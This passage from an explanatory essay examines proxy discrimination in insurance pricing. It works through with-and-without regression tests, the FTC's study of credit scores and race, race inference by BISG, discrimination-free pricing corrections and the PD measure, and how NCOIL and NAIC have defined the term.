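An auditor can investigate why a feature is useful by fitting the same model twice, once without the protected attribute and once with it. If the feature was partly a proxy for the attribute, its weight will usually shrink in the second model. The change shows how much of the feature's predictive power came from its correlation with the protected group, which makes Prince and Schwarcz's definition measurable. The second model is only for the audit, and the insurer keeps pricing with the first.

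### Omitted variable bias

Statisticians call the reason for the change "omitted variable bias". When a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the weights of any inputs correlated with that variable include part of its effect.

Suppose that claims follow the rule

Y = a + bP + cT + e.

Here a is a base cost, b is what the feature adds, c is what membership of the protected group adds, and e is everything else, which is uncorrelated with P and T. A regression of Y on P alone gives P a weight of Cov(P,Y)/Var(P). Cov, the covariance, measures how far two variables move together, and Var, the variance, measures how much one of them varies. Substituting the rule for Y gives

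weight on P without T = b + c × Cov(P,T)/Var(P) = b + cd.

The last term, d, is the slope of P in a regression that predicts T. If both variables are yes-or-no, d is the protected group's share among people with the feature minus its share among people without it. If the model has other inputs, d is the slope with those inputs held fixed.

Among the 200 policyholders, 80% of people in the district belong to the protected group, compared with 20% elsewhere, so d is 0.6. In case C, claims are 100 + 50T + 30P, in pounds. The weight on the address is therefore 30 + 50 × 0.6 = £60 without the group and £30 with it. Half of the £60 surcharge is proxying. Cases A and B, from the earlier comparison of the four tests, have the same surcharge for other reasons:

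| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims (£) | 100 + 100T | 120 + 60P | 100 + 50T + 30P |
| Weight on address, without group | £60 | £60 | £60 |
| Weight on address, with group | £0 | £60 | £30 |
| Share of surcharge due to proxying | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Under the formula, there can be no proxying if the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction (c is zero) or the feature reveals nothing about the attribute (d is zero). The weight can also rise when the auditor adds T. If members of the protected group in case C cost £50 less than others, the address would have a weight of 30 − 30 = £0 without group membership in the model and £30 with it. An insurer that did not know who was in the group would therefore see no reason to use the address.

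### Credit scores and race

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) applied the test to a feature that critics had long suspected of being a proxy for race. These scores summarise a person's late payments, debts, applications for new credit and account ages. American car insurers began using them in the mid-1990s to predict claims, not missed premium payments. In 2003, Congress ordered a study of their effects on minority and low-income customers.

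Five insurers, which together had 27% of the market in 2000, supplied records of policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The Federal Trade Commission added race and ethnicity from Social Security records and the median income of each customer's census tract, a small area used for the US census. Black customers had much lower scores than others. Of the Black customers, 26% were in the lowest-scoring tenth of all customers and only 3% were in the highest-scoring tenth.

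Lower scores went with higher claims within each racial and ethnic group, so the scores, unlike the address in case A, were not standing in for race alone. To find out whether they were partly standing in for race, the Commission modelled claims for four types of cover. The first column of figures below compares Black customers with non-Hispanic white customers when the model includes the usual risk factors but no credit score. The last two columns compare the lowest-scoring tenth of customers with the highest-scoring tenth.

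| Type of cover | Claims of Black customers relative to white | Lowest scores relative to highest, without race and income | The same, with race and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 1.01 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Injury to other people | 1.48 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision damage to own car | 1.43 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft, fire and other damage to own car | 1.63 | 1.95 | 1.74 |

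The formula explains the pattern. Black and white customers cost about the same to insure for damage to other people's property, so there was almost no racial difference in cost for the score to stand in for. Asian customers cost 17% more than white customers on that cover, but their scores were about average, so a low score did not identify them. On the other three types of cover, Black and Hispanic customers cost more and had lower scores, so the effect of the score fell when the Commission added race to the model.

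It then calculated the effect of this on each group's predicted costs, using the weights on the scores from the models with race and income but leaving out the weights on race and income themselves. Using credit scores raised the predicted costs of Black customers by 10.0% with the ordinary weights and by 8.9% with the adjusted ones. For Hispanic customers, the increases were 4.2% and 3.5%. Proxying therefore accounted for about a ninth of the increase for Black customers and about a sixth of the increase for Hispanic customers.

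The Commission concluded that scores had "little effect" as a proxy. That is a fair description of the size, but a ninth is enough to meet Prince and Schwarcz's condition that usefulness derive "at least in part" from the correlation. The Commission also put the result in perspective by running the same test on ordinary rating factors:

| Feature | Effect on Black customers' predicted costs, without and with race and income | Effect on Hispanic customers' predicted costs, without and with race and income |
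|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 10.0%, 8.9% | 4.2%, 3.5% |
| Risk of the area | 5.4%, 4.7% | 3.3%, 2.2% |
| Years with the insurer | 0.4%, 0.1% | 2.4%, 1.9% |
| Earlier claims | 2.4%, 2.2% | 0.3%, 0.2% |

Like credit scores, other factors owed part of their effect to proxying, and their share was similar or larger. One could take this as a defence of credit scores or as evidence against the other factors. It also supports Tschantz's worry that a definition of proxy discrimination with no minimum threshold would cover almost everything an insurer uses.

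### Scores that could not stand in for race

The Federal Trade Commission then built its own credit scores. It chose 15 of 180 credit variables for a baseline score, then repeated the selection with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income in the regression. Thirteen of the 15 variables stayed the same. It built another score using only the records of non-Hispanic white customers, so that differences between racial groups could not contribute to its predictive power.

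Both new scores predicted claims about as well as the baseline, which is further evidence that proxying for race was not the main reason credit scores predicted claims. But Black customers did no better under them. To narrow the gap, the Commission had to choose variables that predicted claims well and race badly. This cut the share of Black customers in the lowest-scoring tenth from 27% to 14%, but the resulting score predicted claims much less well. The disparate impact of credit scores was thus mostly a separate problem from proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense.

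Consumer groups objected to the report's priorities. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), said the report gave too little emphasis to its own findings on racial impact, the main thing Congress had asked about. Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the five commissioners, dissented. According to the news site insideARM, she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set" and disagreed with the method.

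The data had limitations. Insurers originally supplied them for a study by a firm of consulting actuaries, and not all of them agreed to share their data with the Commission. High-risk drivers were probably under-represented. The records are also about 25 years old, and both credit scoring and insurers' other data have changed since.

### Credit scores and income

Low income is another plausible reason for a poor credit score. It is not usually a protected attribute, but the Federal Trade Commission observed that people generally regard it as an illegitimate basis for insurance prices. In the Commission's data, customers in low-income neighbourhoods cost insurers 16% more than those in high-income neighbourhoods for theft, fire and similar damage. The difference was 5% or less for the other types of cover, so credit scores could predict little there by standing in for income.

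This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a neighbourhood's median income is a poor guide to any one household's income, and errors in a control variable make the test underestimate proxying. Suppose an auditor of case C has records that put 10% of people, at random, in the wrong group. Adding the recorded group would reduce the weight on the address from £60 to about £44, whereas accurate records would reduce it to £30. The auditor would conclude that 27% of the surcharge was proxying, when the true figure is 50%. With 20% in the wrong group, the estimate would drop to 13%.

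Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2017), in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, used a measure of income closer to the individual household. (Schwarcz also co-wrote the definition that the test quantifies.) They followed households that had bought both car and home insurance from the same American company, and measured income by the insured value of the home, recorded in the home policy, and by the median income of the census tract. They found that, with either measure, the credit score did not act as a proxy for income in a standard actuarial model of car insurance claims.

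It is reassuring that the two measures agree, but neither measures income directly. A retired couple with little to live on may own a valuable house, and a well-paid young family may have a small one. Some proxying could therefore remain hidden, for the same reason as in case C. The sample also came from a single insurer and included only people with home insurance, which probably left out many of the poorest drivers. The result is good evidence that the score's predictive power at that company did not come mainly from income, but it does not address race.

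### Credit as a measure of care

If credit scores do not work mainly through race or income, they must predict claims for some other reason. The insurance industry favours the explanation that someone careful enough to pay bills on time and avoid heavy debts may also drive cautiously and keep the brakes in good repair. Linda Golden, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, went further in remarks reported by Insurance Journal (2007), describing risk-taking as a biochemically based personality trait that might affect both people's credit and their driving.

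The Federal Trade Commission considered several alternative explanations for why customers with low credit scores cost insurers more. People in financial trouble might be stressed and less attentive to the road. They might claim for small dents that a richer driver would pay to fix, share a car among more drivers and so put more miles on it, or skimp on maintenance. The Commission could test only the last explanation. If poor maintenance were the main cause, credit scores should matter much less for new cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. But the lowest-scoring customers cost 1.68 times as much as the highest-scoring ones among owners of the newest cars, compared with 1.81 times among owners of the oldest.

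The Commission's other figures also count against the idea that people with low scores claim more often only because they claim for smaller losses. When a driver damages someone else's property, the other party usually files the claim, yet these claims were 1.78 times as frequent in the lowest-scoring tenth as in the highest. The average claim was also slightly larger in the lowest-scoring tenth. These figures don't show whether the extra claims come from careless driving, stress or higher mileage, and the Commission declined to choose between those explanations.

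Later evidence came from devices that record how people drive. United Policyholders' *Insurers Say Data Shows Low Credit Scores Predict Risky Driver Behaviors* describes an insurers' trade association white paper that used data from January 2017 to June 2019. In that data, drivers with poor credit were more likely to brake and accelerate hard. This fits the theory about care, but people also brake hard in heavy traffic.

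The with-and-without test works for innocent attributes as well as protected ones. An insurer could add hard braking and acceleration to its model and see how far the weight on the credit score fell. A large drop would suggest that the score had been standing in for driving style. The insurer could then price by driving style directly and rely less on the credit score.

### When the change in a weight misleads

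The test is simplest for an ordinary regression with a few distinct inputs, but insurers often use methods such as ridge regression, which splits weight between duplicate features. Suppose the insurer in case C records the district twice, as a postcode and as a council area. With a small penalty on large weights, each would get a weight of about £30 when the model leaves out the group and £15 when it includes it. An auditor who looked only at the postcode would see a drop of £15, half the true figure. If the insurer recorded the district in ten ways, each weight would drop by only £3.

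A larger penalty also distorts the proportions. In the earlier ridge example based on case A, adding the group reduced the weight on the address by 78%, from £50 to £11, even though the address is useful only as a proxy.

A lasso, by contrast, tends to keep one of two similar features and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. When the auditor adds the protected attribute, the weight on an address might fall to zero because the lasso has switched to another measure of location. Gillis and Spiess saw this kind of instability in their simulated loans. The Federal Trade Commission's scores varied in a similar way. The score built from white customers' records used eight variables that were not in the baseline, although the two scores predicted about equally well. Comparing each group's predictions from the models with and without the protected attribute is therefore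 safer than relying on a single weight.

The test's result also depends on what else is in the model. Suppose the £50 difference between groups in case C comes entirely from car theft. Parking on certain streets adds £62.50 to a person's expected claims, and 90% of the protected group but 10% of the others park there, whether or not they live in the district. If the model has no data on parking, adding the group still halves the weight on the address, from £60 to £30. If the model includes data on who parks on those streets, the weight is £30 with or without the group, so the test detects no proxying.

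Something similar may have affected the Commission's largest result. Its measure of an area's risk came from claims for damage to other people's property, so it captured accidents much better than theft. Because Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely to have their cars stolen, the Commission warned that race might have been acting as a proxy for features of the neighbourhood in its model of theft, fire and similar damage. Better data on theft might have reduced the apparent proxy effect of credit scores for that cover.

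No statistical rule sets how large a drop has to be before a feature counts as a proxy. The Commission considered a drop of one ninth small. Someone who thinks no part of a price should depend on race could object to any drop.

### Guessing who belongs to the group

The test requires knowing the protected attribute. American insurers rarely record race, so auditors often infer it from names and addresses. Lending regulators have relied on such guesses in car loan cases since 2013, and recently proposed insurance rules in Colorado and New York discuss using them too.

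The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

Pr[T=r | s, g] = Pr[T=r | s] × Pr[g | T=r] / Σ Pr[T=r′ | s] × Pr[g | T=r′].

Here s is the surname, g is the area, and the sum runs over every racial group r′. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans live in a certain area. The probability that a resident of that area with that surname is Black is 0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. An extended version, BIFSG, also uses first names. Both versions assume that names and areas are unrelated within each racial group. This assumption fails when, for instance, relatives with the same surname live near one another.

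Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how such guesses affect an audit. They used data on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. Then they used BIFSG to assign each voter to the most likely group and compared the results with the self-reported data.

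The guesses were right for 74% of the people labelled Black. But only 65% of the voters who said they were Black were labelled Black, and most of the rest were labelled white. Such errors make the groups look more alike, because each inferred group contains people from the others. On average, Black voters' quotes were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. When Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of mixing the groups, the gap shrank to $1.71.

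The audit with inferred race nevertheless produced a larger gap, of $3.42. The errors depended on where people lived, because BIFSG uses their addresses. It is more likely to label Black voters as white if they live in mostly white areas, and white voters as Black if they live in mostly Black areas. If quotes are higher in areas with many Black residents, these errors exaggerate the gap. The gap was still too large after Xin and colleagues held age, sex and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment fixed, at $2.27 with inferred race compared with $1.74 with self-reported race.

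The quotes varied only by zip code, age and sex, so location had an unusually large role. The distortion might be smaller in quotes that also reflected each person's driving record. Still, the results make it hard to defend using inferred race by arguing that its errors can only hide disparities.

Xin and colleagues studied the price gap between groups, but errors in recorded group membership matter at least as much for the with-and-without test. Random errors hide proxying, as in the version of case C with mislabelled people. The effect of errors that correlate with address is harder to predict, especially when address is also the suspected proxy. In the earlier example, where an official's records of group membership were influenced by where people lived, the weight on address in case A fell below zero.

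### Testing prices instead of claims

An outside auditor may not have claims records either, but can ask an insurer for quotes. Huang and Hooker do this, using quoted prices instead of claims in both regressions. They take the comparison of weights from the economists Pope and Sydnor, who also proposed a way to correct a model for proxying. Huang and Hooker also ask how an auditor can tell whether a change in a weight is more than chance.

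They found two mistakes in the standard calculation. It treats the gaps between prices and the regression's predictions as random noise, but a pricing algorithm always gives the same customer the same quote. The gaps arise because the auditor's simple model does not match the insurer's formula. Correcting for this changed the estimated margins of error by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction.

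The other mistake is to treat the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. The variance of the change in a weight is

Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2Cov(b₁, b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the weights without and with the protected attribute. Suppose that each has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of £10 and that their correlation is 0.95. An auditor who ignored the last term would put the standard error of the change at about £14, when it is really about £3. A drop of £10 would then look like chance, although it is more than three times its standard error.

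Correcting this mistake revealed the signs of proxy discrimination at all 34 Illinois car insurers, while the standard formula flagged none. In a separate test, every insurer charged $34 to $158 more a year in minority zip codes than in white ones of comparable risk.

Huang and Hooker would also have the auditor set a tolerance in advance and pass a firm only if the data show that any effect lies within it. If the sample is too small to tell, the auditor would return a verdict of "insufficient information", so a firm could not pass merely because the auditor had too few records.

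Better standard errors do not fix the main weakness of using prices. In case A, the insurer charges £120 plus £60 for living in the district. An auditor who regressed those prices on the address would get a weight of £60, and adding the group would leave it at £60, because the address already explains every price exactly. The auditor would therefore find no proxying, even though case A is the clearest example of it. The weight changes only if the group helps to explain prices that the auditor's other variables do not, for instance because the insurer uses inputs that the auditor cannot see. The auditor would need the claims to discover that people in the district cost more only because of who lives there.

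## Prices that infer the protected attribute, and how to correct them

A price based only on neutral features is an average of the groups' costs, weighted by how likely a person with those features is to belong to each group. In case A, where each group's cost is the same at both addresses, these weights produce the whole £60 surcharge for living in the district.

Actuaries who study the problem attribute proxy discrimination to these weights, so their account closely resembles induced use. It also suggests a remedy: keeping what each feature adds to the cost and replacing the weights. Prince and Schwarcz include such models among their proposed reforms.

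### Setting the protected attribute to its average

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a two-step correction. The analyst first fits a regression that includes the protected attribute, as in the with-and-without test. The insurer then prices every applicant as if they had the average value of the attribute.

In case C, claims are 100 + 50T + 30P and half of the policyholders are members, so the insurer sets T to 0.5 for everyone. It charges £125 outside the district and £155 inside it, compared with £110 and £170 before the correction. If it left out the 50T term, it would charge £100 and £130, which is £25 too little on average.

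| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims (£) | 100 + 100T | 120 + 60P | 100 + 50T + 30P |
| Price elsewhere and in the district, uncorrected | £120, £180 | £120, £180 | £110, £170 |
| Price elsewhere and in the district, corrected | £150, £150 | £120, £180 | £125, £155 |
| Extra paid by the protected group on average, uncorrected | £36 | £36 | £36 |
| Extra paid by the protected group on average, corrected | £0 | £36 | £18 |

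The correction removes the surcharge in case A, leaves it unchanged in case B and halves it in case C, in line with the induced-use test. The insurer needs group membership only in the records it uses to fit the model, so it never has to ask new applicants which group they belong to.

### The general formula

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, extended the idea to any statistical model. Their price for a person with neutral features x is

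h\*(x) = Σ E[Y | X=x, T=t] × Pr\*(T=t),

where the sum runs over every value t of the protected attribute. E[Y | X=x, T=t] is the best estimate of the claims of a person with those features and that value. Pr\*(T=t) is the weight on that value, and it must be the same whatever the features are. The obvious choice is the value's share of the whole portfolio. A model fitted without the protected attribute uses Pr(T=t | X=x) instead, and that is where the inference enters.

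In a linear model, this gives the same price as Pope and Sydnor's method. The two methods can give different prices in the multiplicative models that insurers often use. If membership multiplies a cost of £100 by four, entering a half for everyone gives £200, whereas the average of £100 and £400 is £250.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the formula with an invented health insurance portfolio in which women claim more often than men and 85% of smokers are women. Smokers average 0.229 claims a year and non-smokers 0.176. The correction changes the rates used for pricing to 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70% of the apparent difference came from using smoking to infer sex.

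In a larger simulation, Lindholm and colleagues generated 100,000 policies with three kinds of claim, including one for the costs of childbirth. Smoking had no effect on those costs, but 80% of smokers were women. When the researchers trained neural networks without gender as an input, the childbirth model produced higher prices for smokers.

The formula also has a causal interpretation. Suppose the features affect the claims, the protected attribute may affect both, and no unmeasured factor affects both. If the weights are the portfolio's shares, the corrected price is E[Y | do(X=x)], the expected claims if someone set the features to x. Lindholm and colleagues do not rely on this interpretation, because a car insurer may use more than 50 features and would struggle to draw a credible causal graph for them. Without the causal assumptions, the formula still breaks the statistical link between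 the features and the protected attribute, but it may not isolate the features' effect on claims.

The correction also fails for perfect proxies. If one of the features is a degree from a girls' college, the insurer needs to know what a man with that degree would cost to insure, and there are no such men. The insurer could drop the feature, or assume that men cost a fixed percentage more or less than women whichever college they attended. Making that assumption keeps more information, but no data could confirm it. The same problem arises in Tschantz's gym example, where everyone in a locker room is of the same sex.

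### When the correction hurts the protected group

A correction for proxying can raise the protected group's prices. In the variant of case C where members cost £50 less than others in the same area, an insurer that knows only addresses charges everyone £90. The corrected prices are £105 in the district and £75 elsewhere, so members pay on average £18 more than others, although they cost the insurer on average £32 less.

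Lindholm and colleagues call this effect "masking". In their simulation, if most smokers are men, a model without gender undercharges smokers because it treats them as probable men, who claim less. They say that their method does not try to correct for historical or current injustice, and that the law may not require the correction unless a protected group is also at a disadvantage. Prince and Schwarcz's definition would not cover the £90 price either, because it requires a disparate impact. So a regulator who wanted to protect the group would need to check who gains before ordering the correction.

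### What the correction costs

Among all prices that use only the neutral features, the uncorrected one is the most accurate, so removing proxying reduces accuracy unless there was no proxying to remove. The size of the loss depends on what the insurer would otherwise do. According to Pope and Sydnor, their method keeps predictions more accurate than a rule that restricts the contentious features outright. This holds in the three cases, apart from one tie. The table gives the typical gap between a person's price and their expected claims, measured as the square root of the average squared gap.

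| Pricing method | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By address, uncorrected | £40 | £0 | £20 |
| By address, corrected | £50 | £0 | £25 |
| Same price for everyone | £50 | £30 | £36 |

Banning the address would be a serious mistake in case B, and in case C it would remove the £30 that the district actually adds. In case A the address is only a proxy, so correcting the price and banning the address have the same effect.

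An insurer that made the correction when its rivals did not could also lose the customers who cost less to insure. If it charged £150 everywhere in case A while a rival charged £120 outside the district, it might keep only the people inside, who cost £180 each. This is adverse selection, and it is a reason to apply such a rule to every insurer in a market. Lindholm and colleagues mention the risk but do not estimate it.

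The corrected prices may not add up to the expected claims. In the smoking example, they would cover 110.77 claims, but the portfolio produces 112. The insurer could add the same amount to every price, raise every price by the same percentage, or change the weights. Giving women a weight of 48.3%, instead of their 44.8% share of the portfolio, makes the totals match. For attributes with more than two values, Lindholm and colleagues suggest using whichever weights make the totals match and are closest to the real shares. In their simulation of 100,000 policies, the shortfall was only 0.2%, so the choice of method hardly mattered there.

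### Removing proxying does not equalise prices

In case B, the protected group still pays £36 more on average after the correction, because more of its members live where claims are higher. A rule requiring equal average prices, which computer scientists call demographic parity, would need a different adjustment.

To equalise the averages in case B without using group membership, the insurer would have to charge everyone £150. Otherwise it would have to take £18 off every member's price and add £18 to everyone else's. A group member would then pay £162, while a neighbour outside the group with the same claims record would pay £198. In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) discuss this as direct discrimination introduced to achieve parity. They add that the adjustment would vary between insurers, depending on who their customers were.

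A price can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail tests of fairness between groups. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) constructed a statistical model with no proxy discrimination and found that its natural price failed all three of the most popular tests. They called this puzzling. The explanation may be that the tests compare outcomes for groups, whereas the correction concerns how the insurer arrives at a price.

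### Measuring how much proxying a price contains

An auditor may want to know whether the proxying in a price is large enough to matter. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, answer by finding the closest price that contains none. They allow any price of the form

c + Σ v(t) × E[Y | X=x, T=t],

where c is a constant and the weights v(t) do not depend on the features, are not negative and add up to at most 1. Their measure, PD, is the average squared distance from the actual price π(X) to the closest price of this kind, divided by the variance of the actual price. It runs from 0 to 1.

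In case A, each group's cost is the same at both addresses, so the closest allowed price is a flat £150 and PD is 1. In case B, PD is 0. In case C, the closest allowed prices are £125 and £155. Half of the surcharge in case C is proxying, but PD is 0.25 because the measure squares the differences. A PD of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the surcharge is proxying.

They also use an existing measure of inequality between groups, UF, which is the share of the variance in prices that lies between the groups' averages. Before correction, UF is 0.36 in all three cases. In case C, the correction halves all price differences, so the gap between the groups falls from £36 to £18 but UF stays at 0.36. Lindholm and colleagues found the same pattern in their own example, where UF stayed at one third. The gap in pounds is more informative for anyone who cares about what people pay.

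PD can also be broken down by feature or by customer. The breakdown by feature measures how much of the proxying is due to each one. Features overlap, so their separate contributions do not normally add up to the total, but Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, give shares that do. The breakdown by customer gives a figure for each person. In case C, everyone in the district pays £15 too much, including the 20 who are not members of the protected group, and everyone elsewhere pays £15 too little, including the 20 who are members. Proxying therefore harms the protected group on average, but the individuals it harms are those who share the group's features, whether or not they are members.

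PD compares prices with what each group costs, so it detects the proxying in case A, which a regression on prices alone does not. However, the auditor needs data on claims and protected attributes, and a good model of both. Where several models are plausible, Lindholm and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison price that does best under the least favourable model.

The limit on the weights causes a more awkward problem. It is meant to catch insurers that exaggerate a feature's effect. If the insurer in case C charged £90 more in the district instead of £60, PD would rise from 0.25 to 0.44. But the limit also catches ordinary profit margins. If an insurer in case B added 20% to every price, it would charge £144 and £216. The £72 difference exceeds the £60 that the district adds to claims, so PD would no longer be zero. Lindholm and colleagues concede that this "appears excessive". They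 propose separating the predicted cost from the commercial adjustment, testing the prediction with PD and requiring the adjustment to be unrelated to the protected attribute.

PD and the 2022 correction give different results for masking. When members cost £50 less and everyone pays £90, PD is zero because the price is constant, yet the correction would change the price to £105 and £75. PD, the newer measure, seems the better guide here, since it is hard to see how a price that is the same for everybody could discriminate by proxy.

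### Correcting prices without seeing the protected attribute

All of this requires data that insurers often lack. Asking about gender may be feasible, but customers could find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive and answer them untruthfully. Lindholm and colleagues also cite Prince and Schwarcz's warning that collecting such data might face legal challenge. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) partly addresses this lack of data with a neural network that an insurer can train when it knows the protected attribute of only some policyholders.

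*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* proposes a method that also keeps the protected attribute from the insurer. The insurer sends claims and transformed versions of the neutral features to a trusted third party. That party holds a record of each person's protected attribute with noise deliberately added, fits a separate cost model for each value of the attribute and returns the averaged price. The noise protects individuals in the same way as randomised response in surveys, where people sometimes answer at random so that nobody can be sure whether any one answer is true.

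Ignoring the noise would undo much of the correction. If the records in case A put a random 10% of people in the wrong group, the corrected prices would be about £136 and £164 instead of £150 everywhere. But a third party that knows the error rate can recover the true averages. In the district, the recorded members have total claims of £14,600 and the recorded others £3,400, ignoring chance variation. Each figure is 90% of one group's true total plus 10% of the other's, and solving the two equations gives £16,000 for the real members and £2,000 for the rest. The same calculation gives the true numbers of people, 80 and 20, so the true averages are £200 and £100.

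Using the wrong error rate would leave some proxying in the prices. If the third party assumed 5%, the district would still pay about £18 more. The paper therefore develops estimators for both known and unknown error rates, proves guarantees for both, and tests them on simulated and real data. The approach suits noise added on purpose. It is less obviously suited to race inferred from names and addresses, because Xin and colleagues found that those errors depended on where people lived, which a single error rate cannot describe.

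### Insensitive prices and competing goals

In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) define discrimination by how fast a price changes when an analyst scales the protected attribute up slightly. They look for the probability distribution closest to the real one under which that rate of change is zero. They require expected claims to stay unchanged for each group of people with the same permitted features, so that no such group subsidises another.

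They tested the method on a simulated car insurance portfolio of 500,000 policyholders. Gender and marital status were the protected attributes, and the insurer could use hours driven and car value. The price was the expected claim plus a loading for the worst 10% of outcomes.

| Price made insensitive to | Sensitivity to gender | Sensitivity to marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.69 | 1.39 |
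| Gender | 0 | 1.65 |
| Marital status | 1.89 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| A compromise between the two | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Removing the sensitivity to one attribute increased the sensitivity to the other, which is a warning for regulators who address protected attributes one at a time. Removing both required the largest departure from the real distribution. Miao and Pesenti offer the compromise for cases where no solution exists.

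The method does not remove proxying from expected costs, however. It keeps expected claims unchanged for people with the same features, so it keeps the £180 and £120 of case A, which reflect the inference about group membership. Only the loading for risk can change. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future research. Their measure also depends on how the analyst numbers the categories. If women are coded as −1 and men as +1, with equal numbers of each, a linear model's expected cost has zero sensitivity to gender, however large the difference in cost between the sexes.

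Instead of imposing one definition, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, search for compromises among four goals:

- Accuracy, judged by the size of the prediction errors and by how well the model ranks customers by risk.
- Group fairness, the ratio of women's average predicted premium to men's.
- Individual fairness, how sharply premiums jump between customers with nearly identical features.
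- Counterfactual fairness, an estimate of how much a customer's premium would change if their sex were different.

Boonen and colleagues fitted a range of pricing models using traditional regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost was more accurate but widened the disparities. The model they call Orthogonal did best on group fairness, while Synthetic Control did best on individual and counterfactual fairness. They then used a genetic algorithm to combine the models in different proportions, and kept the mixtures that could not improve on one goal without doing worse on another. They picked one that did reasonably well on accuracy and all three kinds of fairness, and report that it gave a better balance than any single model.

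The search shows the trade-offs, but none of the four goals is to remove proxying. Case B has no proxying, yet it would score 1.27 for group fairness, where 1 is equality. The counterfactual measure compares the premiums of men and women with similar features. If it compared members and non-members at the same address in case A, it would show no difference, although the whole surcharge there is proxying.

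## Which test laws, regulators and courts use

Whether an insurer has to correct its prices for proxying depends on the law that applies to it. Under some rules, the answer depends on intent, under others on correlation and outcome, and under others on why a feature is predictive. A few rules instead list the features that a firm may use.

### The state legislators chose intent

Three months after Prince presented her definition to the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), its committee on race adopted a different one. The text released by NCOIL (2021) limits proxy discrimination to "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for one based on race, colour, creed, national origin or sexual orientation, with "the purpose of discriminating against a consumer". The insurer must therefore both intend the substitution and make it in order to deny someone insurance or a better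 rate because of a listed trait.

Prince's definition requires a disparate impact and predictive power that arises from the correlation, but not intent. NCOIL's requires intent instead, so it could cover an insurer that meant to use a proxy for race but was wrong about the correlation. It would not cover an insurer whose algorithm found a proxy for race on its own, even if all of the feature's predictive power came from race.

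At a meeting recorded in NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting Interim Committee Meeting* (2021), the sponsors argued that the ordinary word "proxy" implies a deliberate act, and that a definition without intent would merge with disparate impact. Senator Neil Breslin read out dictionary entries about giving someone authority to act for another person. But one of his entries also covered a thing that stands for something else a person is trying to measure, which is the sense statisticians use and involves no authority.

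Erin Collins, speaking for a trade association of mutual insurers, warned that no rating factor could pass a test based on outcomes. She said insurers might have to stop pricing by a car's age if a minority happened to drive a disproportionate number of two-year-old cars, and would have to start asking customers about traits they do not now record. Her concern about car age does not apply to Prince's definition, under which age would be a proxy only if it predicted claims because of who drove such cars. Her concern about collecting data still applies, because checking this requires data on the trait.

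Birnbaum, the consumer advocate, offered a rival definition, under which an insurer discriminates by proxy if it uses a permitted factor that causes "unnecessary, disproportionate outcomes" for a protected class, and the factor causes them at least partly because it is significantly correlated with membership of that class. Unlike Prince's definition, this one requires the correlation to explain the outcome rather than the factor's usefulness. In case B, where claims depend only on the address, the protected group pays £36 more solely because more of its members live in the district. The correlation therefore explains the outcome in both case A and case B, and only the word "unnecessary" can distinguish them. Birnbaum explained that word by describing a factor that actually predicts the protected class and has only a spurious link to claims, which fits case A.

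His example was home insurance in the 1990s. Insurers had refused cover for old or low-value homes, which shut out many communities of colour. After a legal challenge they switched to assessing the home's condition, which Birnbaum said predicted losses better. Nat Shapo, a former insurance regulator in Illinois, replied that settling a lawsuit did not mean the insurers had found their old factors to be more closely linked to race than to losses.

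The committee adopted the sponsors' definition by seven votes to three. Assemblyman Kevin Cahill, who voted against it, cited a recent Iowa law review article on proxy discrimination without intent.

NCOIL's definition is narrow, but its text makes a rate based on proxy discrimination unfairly discriminatory even when the insurer can justify the rate actuarially. Accuracy is therefore no defence for an intentional proxy. The definition's list omits sex and gender, a gap that those at the meeting missed. When a legislator from Michigan asked about gender, NCOIL's chief executive told her that the definition would preclude the intentional use of a substitute for it.

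The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) quoted the definition as an NCOIL model law. A model law is a template that binds insurers only in states that enact it.

### The commissioners left the term undefined

In its AI principles, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body for officials who regulate insurers, calls on firms to "avoid proxy discrimination against protected classes" but does not define the term. Meeting materials from NAIC (2021) list several definitions. The one attributed to the Federal Trade Commission concerns whether a variable acts "in whole or in part" as a statistical proxy for an excluded one. The with-and-without test measures this. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance* reports a long debate among the commissioners over what proxy discrimination means.

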